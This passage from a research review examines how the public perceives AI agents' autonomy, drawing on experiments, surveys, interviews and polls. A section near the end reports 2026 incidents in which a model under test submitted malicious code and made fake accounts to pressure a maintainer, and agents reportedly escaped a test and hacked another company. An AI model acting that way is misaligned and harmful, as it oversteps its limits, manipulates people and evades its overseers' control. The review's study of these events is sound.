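Across all four experiments and all the reactions, sentience had a larger average effect (0.90) than autonomy (0.70). Threat was the exception, since in the two combined experiments autonomy made people more likely to believe that AI may do harm, while sentience did not. But this effect was tiny, accounting for about 1% of the variation in one experiment and 0.3% in the other.

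Autonomy had no significant effect on support for bans in any of the three experiments that tested it. Sentience had no consistent effect either, raising support in the second experiment, lowering it in the third and leaving it unchanged in the fourth. People who saw more harm in AI tended to favour bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. Reading a few lines about one imaginary assistant apparently shifted people's sense of threat slightly but didn't consistently change their support for a global ban.

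Corion is also unlike the agents on sale. It drops its assigned work to follow its own interests, which goes well beyond the intermediate autonomy of a product like Dots. Participants only read about Corion, whereas the owner of a real agent has to infer its autonomy from what it does. The experiments show that believing an agent can feel makes people think it more autonomous, and vice versa, but the size of these effects could be quite different in daily use.

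### People who built the mechanism themselves

Knowing how a system works may not stop people from seeing choices in it. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, November 2026) is an interview study of ten women who had built or modified their own agentic companions, which are AI companions with features such as long-term memory, timers and tools that let them act while the user is away. Nine of the women described their companions as romantic partners. Six had never programmed before they started.

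One participant had set a timer that woke her AI companion at intervals, and she let the companion use the web. She had once mentioned, in passing, her regret about a school she never attended. After one scheduled wake-up, the companion looked up the school's website, and she was very moved. When the interviewer asked whether it mattered that a program had triggered this, she said it did not, because the program only woke the companion and "what he wanted to do" was his own decision, made on the spot. Another participant said she knew that AI has no consciousness, yet her companion felt to her more like a being with a soul.

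These women were switching stances much as Dennett had described, using the design stance to set the timer and the intentional stance to make sense of what followed. The participant with the timer was also partly right. Her code set when the model would run but not what it would do, so by the definition of autonomy used here, the companion did choose its own step. Feng and colleagues conclude that people perceive autonomy where the configuration leaves a choice to the model. The evidence does not show that the companion *wanted* to look up the school.

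Faults did not always lead the women to see more of a mind in their companions, although Harris's account implies that they would. One woman grew tired of a companion that kept choosing the wrong tools, looked for technical causes such as the length of her prompt, and started using another model more. Another was hurt when her companion failed to remember her, even though she saw the failure as an engineering problem. All the women had formed lasting attachments before Feng and colleagues recruited them through a single social media platform, so their reactions are weak evidence of how people who use an agent to file expenses would react.

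Feng and colleagues also read the code of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants that use much the same mechanisms. In the companion called pulse, a timer starts the model while the user is away and has it choose whether to explore, create something, contact the user or rest. Even if the model chooses rest, the program saves a short note about the period. The model can draw on this note later, so the user may hear what the companion "did" that afternoon. An assistant called Sentient also runs while its user is away, but it merges duplicate records about the user and resolves contradictions between them. Its user gets no explanation and notices at most that the replies have changed.

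Both programs act alone for a while and store the result, which the companion turns into a story about itself and the assistant turns into an updated file. Feng and colleagues inspected the code without running it and interviewed only companion users, so they don't know whether the assistant's users believe it does less than the companion.

### Do chatbots get too much credit and agents too little?

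These findings suggest that people may attribute too much agency to warm chat assistants and too little to agents that work silently. None of the studies tested this by comparing the two kinds of system, but their findings are relevant to both parts of the prediction.

The Corion experiments support the half about chat assistants. If a system seems to have feelings, people who know little else about it will probably think it more autonomous. However, participants read as fact that Corion had feelings, while a user who sees "I'm so happy for you" on a screen may take it as good manners. Earlier research reviewed by Pauketat and colleagues also found that people credit social robots with more emotional capacities than robots with an economic role, but not with more cognitive ones. If people respond similarly to chat assistants, warmth will lead them to over-attribute feelings to the assistants,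 and agency to a lesser extent.

The viewers of Heider and Simmel's film watched every movement, whereas the owner of a silent agent often sees only the result. Auto mode in Claude Code has removed most of the approval requests that used to show owners what an agent was about to do. Owners who start each task themselves may also regard the outcome as their own doing, and when the agent keeps succeeding, they have no fault to explain. People who never chose to use an agent, such as airline passengers or insurance customers, may lack even the cue of having started it.

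There is a good argument against this half of the prediction. Viewers saw the triangles as persons because the shapes moved on their own, without showing warmth or using words. Pauketat and colleagues cite research in which people attributed more sentience to figures on a screen after watching them pursue goals, and to a robotic dog when it acted autonomously. If this is right, agents should be easier to recognise as agents than chat assistants ever were. OpenAI and Meta both advertise their personal agents as proactive, and an agent that writes to its owner about a price drop acts on its own, as the triangles did, and also uses language. People might then quickly come to see agency in these systems, and perhaps more of it than the systems have.

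The argument applies to initiative that people can see. An agent that announces what it has started should look like an agent to almost anyone, whether its tone is warm or flat. The argument does not apply to agents that wait for a request and then take forty steps out of sight, or to those that reorganise records overnight. Much of the growth in autonomy described above was in this kind of unseen work. People therefore seem most likely to underestimate a system's agency when they set the goal and the system chooses the means, because their own request is the most visible cause of what follows.

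Owners have a motive to look more closely at their agents. Someone who has connected a payment card has a lot at stake in what the agent does next, and in Waytz and Young's experiments, people attended to agency when they needed to make predictions. But that motive could fade as the agent proves reliable, much as the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

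An experiment could separate the effects of an agent's warmth from those of its visible initiative. Researchers would give several hundred people the same agent for two weeks, with the same tasks and permissions, in one of four versions. It would write either warmly or plainly, and would either report each thing it did unasked or leave people to find the results. A fifth group would use a warm chat assistant that only replies. At the end, everyone would predict what their system would do in new situations, such as whether it would move a meeting without asking. The researchers would then compare the predictions with what it actually did.

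The prediction would hold if people expected the chat assistant to do things it never does, and expected the silent agents to ask permission more often than they do. If users of the silent agents correctly predicted what those agents do, the idea that quiet work conceals agency would be wrong. If reports made predictions accurate and tone made no difference, a lag in public perception would depend on how much of their work the agents show, and very little on how friendly they seem.

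## What surveys show people believe about AI today

Surveys tend to ask what people picture when they think of AI, how they think it works, or whether it has thoughts and feelings. They rarely ask people to predict what an AI system will do. The responses suggest that most people picture something that answers questions. However, some of these surveys would not have detected that respondents knew about agents, even if they did.

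### What comes to mind first

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults in February, found that 29% think first of chatbots when they think of AI. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, 7% mentioned images and videos, and 6% mentioned generative AI or large language models. Under 0.5%, or about 25 people at most, mentioned AI agents. That figure comes from the full results, in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), because the report's chart shows only answers that at least 3% of people gave.

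Respondents answered in their own words, mostly online and sometimes by phone. The researchers then sorted the answers into twenty categories, plus "other" (16%) and no answer (8%). An open question avoids suggesting answers. If the survey had listed "AI agents" as an option, some people would have picked it because it sounded right. The question also comes before any mention of chatbots in the published questionnaire, so the survey had not prompted people to name them.

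Sorting the answers loses information, though, because people who named a chatbot brand went into the chatbot category whatever they had in mind. ChatGPT had included an agent since 2025, and it now includes Dots. Someone whose agent books their flights might still answer "ChatGPT", so the figure for agents could stay near zero long after most people understand what the products do.

Many people have also heard of kinds of AI that they don't name first. In the same survey, 87% had heard at least a little about chatbots, three times the share who named them first. Under 0.5% named driverless cars first, although few Americans can be unaware of them. The share for agents was also under 0.5%. About 35% of adults had a smart speaker such as an Amazon Echo, but only 2% thought first of virtual assistants. The question shows which example of AI comes to mind first, so when a pollster asks about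 "AI" without explanation, most respondents are probably not thinking of agents.

The survey took place too early to show a lag. It was conducted almost seven months before Meta launched Muse, when few people outside software work used an agent. Few answers mentioned agents, as one would expect if public perception were keeping up with use. The result is more useful as a baseline. If agents became common and the share of answers mentioning them stayed below 0.5%, that would be some evidence of a lag, subject to the problem with brand names.

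Far more respondents thought of robots and science fiction than named agents. Some may have had in mind characters like the Terminator, which pursues its goals with much more autonomy than any product on sale, and so may attribute too much agency to AI. Others may have meant a factory robot that repeats one movement all day, and the category doesn't separate the two groups.

### How people think AI works

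In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. The institute focused its own analysis on attitudes but also released the full data. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) separately analyzes what the respondents knew. One survey question was about what happens when someone asks a tool like ChatGPT something.

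| What the AI is doing | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it learned (correct) | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person in the background writes | 6% |

People chose the correct answer hardly more often than the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. But they were not choosing at random, since many more people chose the database than any other option. Regular users did no better than other people, with 27% choosing the correct answer and 44% choosing the database.

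Respondents did somewhat better on how AI learns to write, with 39% correctly answering that it read huge amounts of text. A third thought that programmers had written down rules, and 23% thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. About half (51%) knew that an AI "hallucination" is something the AI made up. Another 21% thought that the AI was creating images in its mind, and 18% thought that too many questions had overwhelmed it.

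Someone who had watched ChatGPT search the web could reasonably choose the database answer as the closest option, even though it was scored as wrong. Many chat assistants search the web before they reply, but they then write new text based on what they find, whereas a database would return a stored answer.

These mistakes are about how AI works, not how much it does on its own, but they could still affect how much agency people think it has. The two most popular wrong answers, that AI looks up answers in a database and that it follows a script, both describe a system that makes no decisions. People who think of AI this way may find it hard to imagine it choosing a flight, though the survey did not test this.

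Another question in the same poll shows how a survey can miss knowledge of agents. When asked what chatbots do, 86% of respondents chose the correct answer, that they "write and answer questions with text". The wrong options included managing spreadsheets (4%) and controlling robots (5%). But an agent with access to a person's files can manage a spreadsheet, so a respondent who knew this might have picked a "wrong" answer, while one who had never heard of agents would have had no difficulty choosing the correct one.

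In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people form such beliefs. At King's College London, they watched 20 students use Copilot, Microsoft's chat assistant, in a sidebar of the Edge browser. The students researched the benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and planned a weekend trip with transport, a museum and a restaurant. They described their thinking aloud as they worked, and the researchers asked them why they thought Copilot had given each answer.

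The students most often pictured Copilot as a search engine that summarises its results. This was close to correct, because Copilot bases its replies on web search results. While it worked, it displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho", and Seymour and colleagues think that cues like this helped to shape what the students believed. If so, an agent's owner might get a fairly accurate idea of what it was doing from a message such as "comparing flights with your calendar", but would keep whatever idea they already had if it displayed nothing.

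The students also had a narrow idea of what counts as AI. All of them considered Copilot a clear example, but many were puzzled when the interviewer asked how AI might be involved in finding cafés on Instagram. They thought of the software that picks TikTok videos as an "algorithm", not as AI. One student believed there was AI on their phone but not on their laptop. People who recognise AI by its chat box may not think of software as AI when it rebooks their flight or sorts their insurance claim.

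Twenty students with an average age of 25 can't show how common these ideas are. The interviews also seem to be older than the paper, because several students listed Bard among the assistants they had used, and Google dropped that name in early 2024. But a much larger survey by Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, suggests that people still go to AI mainly for answers. In *KI macht Spaß* (2026), 41% said they now turn to AI first with almost any question. According to Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026), 58% of people in Germany aged 16 and over use AI, and 34% use it at least once a week.

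In a February survey by Pew Research Center, 86% of Americans who use chat assistants searched for information with them, compared with 51% who used them for entertainment and 48% who made images and videos. The market research firm National Research Group concluded in July that most users don't really know what AI can do beyond basic search, according to MediaPost's *Growth Of Sophisticated AI Use By Consumers Lags* (2026). People who only ask AI questions may still know that agents exist, but they have no experience that would correct the belief, if they hold it, that AI works like a search engine.

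### Whether AI has purposes of its own

A few surveys have asked about agency more directly. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 American adults through Prolific in April 2026. It asked them to think of the most advanced AI agents they knew of and rate eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

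Participants agreed most that current agents are pleasant and sociable (an average of 3.95) and that they recognise and respond to human emotion (3.66). They agreed least that agents "act with purpose and follow their own intentions" (2.94), and their answers to that statement were split almost evenly between agree, disagree and neutral. At first sight, people seem to find AI charming but attribute too little agency to it.

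However, the statement makes two claims. Someone might believe that an agent works purposefully through a task but has no intentions apart from those its owner gave it. This is a fair description of most agents on sale, but a person who believes it has no obvious answer to give. Some would choose neutral, and others would agree or disagree depending on which claim they noticed. A score near the middle could therefore come from people who understand agents quite well.

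Most participants were probably rating chat assistants. Before answering, they read a definition of "AI agent" and saw pictures of chatbots and robots. Of the 89% who said they had interacted with a socially intelligent agent, 97% said it was a chatbot. Participants who disagreed that the system follows its own intentions were right if they were rating one that only replies.

Participants gave an average of 3.55 to the statement that agents take initiative during conversations and offer useful assistance. When they described in their own words what makes an agent seem socially intelligent, a quarter mentioned unrequested help. So people can notice initiative in a conversation and still hesitate to say that the system has intentions. This counts somewhat against the idea that visible initiative will quickly make people see agents as agents. But the survey did not cover actions like starting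 a refund, which is a much stronger cue than offering a tip in a chat.

### Perceived mind since 2021

The Sentience Institute has asked Americans the same questions over several years in its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 1,232 adults in late 2021 and 1,169 in spring 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. In mid-2023 the researchers also asked another 1,099 adults some of the questions about large language models specifically. Respondents moved a slider from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much").

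| Capacity | AI, 2021 | AI, 2023 | Language models, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 62.7 | 67.1 | 57.7 |
| Being rational | 51.4 | 53.8 | 48.0 |
| Experiencing emotions | 34.3 | 36.8 | 32.7 |
| Having feelings | 33.7 | 36.5 | 31.9 |

All four ratings of thought and feeling in AI rose significantly between 2021 and 2023, but by less than five points each, a small change for a period in which chat assistants came into wide use. People also rated how much the average AI has intentions, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rating was 4.04 in 2023 and had not changed significantly.

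The questions about language models covered agency in more detail. The average rating was 45.0 for the ability to control themselves, 42.8 for having their own motivations and 41.6 for deciding their own goals. All three are below the midpoint but far from zero, even though most people then knew language models only as systems that replied to messages. A large minority could also have attributed a lot of agency to these models, which the averages would not show.

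It is also hard to say why people rated language models lower than AI in general. The survey defined robots and AIs as "intelligent entities built by humans", including virtual copies of human brains and things that might exist only in the future. It defined language models as algorithms that recognise, summarise and generate text. Respondents might well see more mind in "entities" than in "algorithms", whatever they thought of ChatGPT.

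Researchers often average such scales into one score for perceived mind, but averaging the four sliders hides the difference between what people believe about AI's ability to think and its ability to feel. In 2023 the two thinking sliders averaged about 60 and the two feeling sliders about 37, which gives a combined score of 49. The thinking sliders are also a poor measure of agency, because a program can analyse a chess position brilliantly and never do anything unless someone asks. Questions about planning and self-control, like those the mock jurors answered, measure agency better.

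*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reported an average of 45.6 for perceived mind in the next wave of the survey, in November and December 2024. If this index uses the same four sliders, the comparable figures are 45.5 for 2021 and 48.6 for 2023. Perceived mind would then have risen after ChatGPT's launch and fallen back within two years, while AI kept improving. The 2024 figure is unweighted and the others are weighted, so a difference of a point or two may mean nothing. The share of people who believed that sentient AI already existed changed little, from 19% in 2023 to 17% in 2024.

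These results are dated, since even the latest is almost two years older than Muse and Dots. But they show that perceived mind doesn't necessarily rise steadily as AI becomes more capable, so a forecast can't simply extend the increase from 2021 to 2023.

### Metaphors for AI

A slider question only measures the capacities that researchers thought to include. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead asked people for the best metaphor for how AI works, and collected nearly 12,000 usable answers through Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024. The most common comparisons were with a tool such as a calculator and with a brain (10% each), followed by a search engine (9%), an assistant and a robot (8% each). Over the period, more people compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and fewer compared it to a computer or a search engine.

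The researchers scored every answer automatically. They measured human-likeness by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of "AI". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "he is a teacher" sounds more natural than "it is a teacher". They measured warmth and competence by comparing the meaning of each answer with lists of words that people associate with those qualities. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and the warmth score by 41%, while the competence score fell by 8%.

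The percentages make the changes look bigger than they may have been. If 10% of metaphors had been human-like at the start, an increase of 34% would bring them to only 13.4%. The warmth score runs from -1 to 1, so a small rise from near zero produces a large percentage increase. The average competence score stayed positive, so people still mostly compared AI to capable things.

Of the three scores, competence is the closest to perceived agency, because in this research it includes the ability to act. As chat assistants spread, people's metaphors for AI became warmer but did not imply greater competence. This fits the idea that talking to a friendly assistant leads people to overestimate its feelings more than its agency, but it isn't conclusive, because competence is different from autonomy.

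The assistant metaphor comes closest to describing an agent. One participant compared AI to a personal assistant who can take on certain tasks but sometimes makes mistakes, which would be a good description of an agent today. However, the category also covers assistants that help people find answers, so the 8% includes people who did not necessarily picture AI doing things for them.

By August 2024, people were becoming less likely to compare AI to a search engine, but a year later 45% of people in the Searchlight poll thought AI looks up answers in a database. These results are compatible, because someone may describe AI as a wise friend when asked for a metaphor and say it uses a database when asked where its answers come from.

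### Who answers the surveys

The metaphor study and the survey by Mathur and colleagues both recruited participants through Prolific. In the 2024 wave of AIMS, Pauketat and colleagues tested how much the source of participants matters by giving the same questions to 1,099 people from panels chosen to match the US population and to 1,510 people from Prolific, using its "Representative Sample" option. The two groups' answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions.

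| Measure | National sample | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived mind, 0 to 100 | 45.6 | 40.6 |
| Sentient AI already exists: yes | 17% | 11% |
| Sentient AI already exists: no | 45% | 64% |
| Had had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Did not finish high school | 10.4% | 0.7% |

Prolific's participants knew AI much better than the national sample did, and saw less of a mind in it. Their greater familiarity doesn't explain the difference, because people who read or watched more about AI tended to see *more* mind in it. That alone would have given the Prolific sample the higher score. Something the researchers did not measure explains most of the gap, so giving less weight to heavy users or weighting by the usual characteristics won't remove it.

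A correction of the same size would change Mathur and colleagues' result only modestly. Five points out of 100 correspond to 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the rating for purpose and intentions would rise from 2.94 to about 3.14, and opinion would still be divided. This is only a rough guide, because the AIMS index does not measure intentions. The problem affects the change in metaphors less, because Cheng and colleagues recruited people from the same site every month, and any constant difference between those people and the public would not alter the trend.

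The samples also differ in how much people use AI. Half of Mathur and colleagues' participants used a chatbot every day, compared with 24% of adults in the Pew Research Center survey two months earlier. If daily users learn about agents faster, surveys on sites like Prolific will show that public understanding has caught up before it has.

### What people mean by "AI agent"

Researchers can define AI before asking about it to get comparable answers. Britain's statistics office (ONS, 2026) defined it in June as technology that learns tasks from large amounts of data. That definition fits a spam filter as well as an agent, so it tells people little about what AI now does. But if researchers use a more specific definition, explaining that some AI products act without asking, they can find out how people feel about this but no longer whether they already knew.

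Without a definition, people apply the term "AI agent" to whatever they like. In a November survey of 2,026 American adults by SEON, a company that sells fraud prevention, 68% said they used an "AI agent" at least once a week for a personal task (Bacudo, 2026, *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*). A survey of 7,675 people, reported in September, found that only 8% of US adults used agentic AI (Rijo, 2026, *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*). The difference is too large to be explained by five weeks of growth in use.

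The lower figure is much closer to known use, such as Muse's reach of about 3% of adults in the United States and Canada. SEON's figure is even higher than the share of Americans who used any chatbot in February (49%). Many of SEON's respondents must have been thinking of ChatGPT, a voice assistant or perhaps the chat window on a bank's website. The number of people who say they use agents, or have heard of them, could therefore rise without anyone learning that AI can act on its own.

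Surveys can avoid the problem with the name by describing what a product does. Pew Research Center did this for household devices. It asked people with a vacuum cleaner whether theirs used AI to clean on its own, for instance by working out the layout of a room, and 14% said yes. A survey about agents could do the same by asking people which description fits the AI products now on sale.

SEON's survey included one question of roughly this kind. Half the respondents, ranging from 34% of Millennials to 65% of Boomers, said they would be uncomfortable if an AI agent used their credit card details to complete a purchase they had requested. These people could evidently imagine an AI system spending their money once someone described it to them, whatever they had meant by "agent" when they reported using one.

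## How use, news coverage and incidents change people's beliefs

People can find out that AI acts on its own by using an agent, reading about agents, or hearing that one has done something alarming. Any of these could change their mental model of AI, meaning what they think a system is and how they expect it to behave. Researchers have studied all three, but they have mostly measured how intelligent, useful or worrying people find AI. Those opinions can change even if people haven't learned how much AI does without approval.

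### What people learn from using AI

Daily users of AI are much more confident than other people that they understand it, but hardly better informed. In July 2026, researchers led by Rutgers University asked 5,154 American adults to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48% for everyone and 49% for daily users, according to *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. If respondents had only two options, random guessing would have averaged about 50%. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults.

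The survey compared different people, so it can't show that use made anyone more confident. Confident people may be more willing to use AI. Either way, daily users who think they already understand AI have little reason to check whether their understanding is out of date.

Comparisons of users' and non-users' attitudes are even harder to interpret. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 62% of people who had seen AI used but never used it themselves. Using AI might reassure people, but people who dislike AI may also avoid it, which would make non-users look more negative even if using AI changed nobody's views. In an older YouGov poll, however, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Users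 may find AI helpful now and still fear what it could become.

Users' beliefs vary with the product too. *Digital Companionship* (2025) compared users of ChatGPT with users of Replika, an AI companion app. Among Replika users, 27.7% believed AI was already sentient, compared with 8.9% of ChatGPT users. Using Replika may have led them to believe this, or people who already think AI can feel may be more likely to want an AI companion.

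Following the same people over time avoids some of these problems. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of repeated sessions with language models, participants in every experimental group felt closer to the model and volunteered more information as the sessions went on. Repeated use evidently changed how people felt about the model, but feeling closer to it is not a belief about what the model would do by itself.

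What people hear about a model before they use it can also still affect their beliefs about it after they first use it. For *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 Americans through Prolific and assigned each person one of six language models. Participants first saw a page introducing the model, but for two-thirds of them the page described a stronger or weaker model from the same company. They then worked with the assigned model to reproduce an image, write a message applying for a sales job, and make up funny acronyms.

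Before using the model, people whose model had been oversold rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a scale from 1 to 7, and people whose model had been undersold rated it at 4.79. Using the model narrowed the gap but did not close it. By design, the oversold group also used weaker models on average, so experience alone should have led them to give lower ratings than the undersold group. Participants changed their ratings according to whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it. The quality of their work made no significant difference.

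If the same effect holds for agents, people could learn more about an agent's autonomy from an advertisement that calls it "proactive" than from their first few tasks with it. OpenAI and Meta both advertise their agents this way, which is evidence against a long lag among people who choose to sign up. An employee whose company turns on an agent inside ChatGPT may never see the advertisement, and may not revise their idea of ChatGPT as long as it meets their expectations. However, the experiment covered only three tasks with a chat assistant, and no participant was asked what the assistant might do unprompted.

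Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use either Operator, an early agent from OpenAI, or a competitor called Manus. Each person attempted two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides, and working out how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Most used chatbots often, but none had experience with agents. They were generally impressed and managed the tasks, but their familiarity with chatbots had not prepared them well for agents, whose abilities did not match their mental models.

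The participants also struggled with how much the agents communicated. Manus shows a detailed log of its actions next to a live view of the computer it is using. An agent's owner may learn no more from a log that is too long to read than from no log at all. The sessions lasted only an hour, and Shome and colleagues did not compare participants' beliefs before and after, so it is unclear how much anyone learned.

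People who describe what they have gained from AI tend to talk about themselves. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports interviews with people about their daily use of chatbots. One participant in Singapore said better communication skills were speeding up her career and giving her more freedom. Another felt AI was helping her become the person she wanted to be. Chatbot users can fairly take credit for what they go on to do. If the owners of agents take credit in the same way, they will learn from use that AI is convenient, but not that it acts on its own.

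None of these studies asked people to predict, both before and after using an agent, what it would do unprompted. Use may therefore teach people more about agents' autonomy than the evidence suggests, especially when an agent surprises its owner.

### Dealing with an agent without knowing it

If nobody tells a customer that an AI agent handled their insurance claim, the customer learns nothing about AI from the experience. They may credit a four-minute approval to a more efficient insurer, or blame an unfair refusal on a careless clerk. As companies use more agents behind the scenes, more people will have experiences like these, and public recognition of them may not rise at all.

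In the Rutgers survey, 76% wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, and 77% wanted schools to disclose when AI evaluates students. Fewer than 6% disagreed with either. These answers suggest that few people would find such notices a nuisance, though they don't show how often people deal with AI without knowing it.

Only a specific notice would teach people about AI's autonomy. "We used AI to process your claim" could describe a chat assistant that summarised a letter for an employee, or an agent that read the file, checked the policy and refused the payment. Customers who picture AI as something that answers questions would probably assume it meant the chat assistant. To correct them, the insurer would have to state what the system decided and whether a person approved it.

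### Human-like wording in the news

Many people will read about agents without ever using one. Journalists often describe AI in human terms, saying that a model "thinks" or "decides", and critics worry that this leads readers to overestimate AI. If the critics are right, the same language could also make people quicker to recognise agents.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views of it. Between January and May 2026 they recruited Americans through Prolific, and 815 remained after they excluded people who did badly on a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles.

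Two groups read about large language models and two read about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. For each technology, both groups read the same facts, but one text used human-like wording and the other used plain wording. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Hou and colleagues also had a fifth group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, to check whether a single reading session could change anyone's views at all.

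They analysed the answers using Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. A Bayes factor can therefore provide evidence that there is no effect, which an ordinary significance test cannot do. The table shows the results for the warnings and for human-like wording about language models.

| Belief | Reading the warnings | Human-like wording |
|---|---|---|
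| AI's overall effect on society | Changed | Evidence of no effect |
| Whether testing can make AI safe | Changed | Evidence of no effect |
| Whether AI will replace people's work | Evidence of no change | Evidence of no effect |
| How far developers are responsible for harm | Evidence of no change | Evidence of no effect |
| How far the AI itself is responsible for harm | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
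| Whether humans could lose control of AI | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of 13 outcomes, including loss of control. The result was inconclusive for the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers.

The warnings had a much clearer effect. The change in opinions about AI's effect on society was about 147,000 times more likely if the warnings had influenced people than if they had not. The change in confidence in safety testing was about 37 times more likely on the same comparison, but it is harder to interpret. People answered different questions about testing before and after the reading, all in the same order, so the later questions might have invited less confident answers. This does not affect the comparison of wordings, because both groups answered the same questions.

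Readers therefore seem to respond more to the information in a text than to human-like language. The Corion experiments by Pauketat and colleagues are consistent with this, since people's views of the assistant's autonomy changed a great deal when the descriptions changed what it could do. Calling an agent a "digital colleague" in an article may matter less than mentioning that the agent sent an email without asking.

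The experiment provides less evidence about perceived agency. The closest topic it covered was loss of control, where the results for language models alone were inconclusive. Even the warnings did not clearly change people's views on loss of control, although a larger group might have shown an effect. Participants were not asked whether AI products now act without approval. They also read the texts only once, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that years of exposure to human-like language could have an effect that one session does not.

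The source of a warning also matters. Engagious (2026), which tests messages on the public, told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked a real software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The model had internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. The institute says no harm resulted.

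That summer, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and neither company knew at first, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

People could learn about AI autonomy faster from incidents like these than from ordinary use. Someone who reads that an agent created fake accounts is unlikely to keep thinking that AI only looks up answers. But they might go from underestimating the autonomy of the AI products they use to overestimating it, because a model's behavior in tests without safeguards doesn't reliably predict what a personal agent will do with a calendar.

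AI risk then became a major news story in September. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. His posts went viral, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Days later Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and the BBC, CBS and the Guardian covered it.

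In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. But much of the coverage was about what future systems might do, so a reader could follow it without learning that an AI product can already buy things.

### Polls before and after September

Repeated polling by Quinnipiac suggests that these events did not change opinion much. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55%, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Six months later, a period that included the incidents, the share was 53%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September.

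However, the question is about people's own daily lives. Someone could become much more worried about a rogue AI and still expect ChatGPT to help them at work. The unchanged result is good evidence that people didn't generally turn against AI in September, but weak evidence about what they learned from the news.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll asked about AI's impact on society instead. In September, 39% said it was negative, up from 36% in August and the highest since the series began in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was similar, the margin on the difference is about 4 points, so the increase could be due to chance.

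Comparisons between pollsters are even less reliable. In February, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In October, AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% said it was developing "too fast" in an AP-NORC Center poll. These similar figures could hide a real change of several points if the two pollsters treated unsure people differently. In Pew's survey, 16% said they were not sure, and many of them might have said "too quickly" if pressed for an answer.

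One pollster can get quite different results from similar questions. In a YouGov (2026) poll on 9–11 May, 71% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast. About three weeks later, 71% of Democrats, 59% of Independents and 66% of Republicans gave that answer to a similar question, which works out at roughly 65% overall. The share is unlikely to have fallen by six points in three weeks with no obvious cause, so some of the difference probably comes from the wording or from chance.

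Polls about human extinction can mislead when compared carelessly. In October 2025, 53% of adults in a Yahoo News/YouGov survey thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll from the following summer in which 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. The gap is more likely to come from pollsters asking different groups different questions than from fear halving in eight months. "Destroy humanity", for example, could include a collapse that leaves survivors.

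### Opinions that did move

Some groups' views have changed a lot. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. This fits Engagious's finding that warnings from AI company leaders persuade liberals more than conservatives, but the increase took place over three years, so September's news can explain at most part of it.

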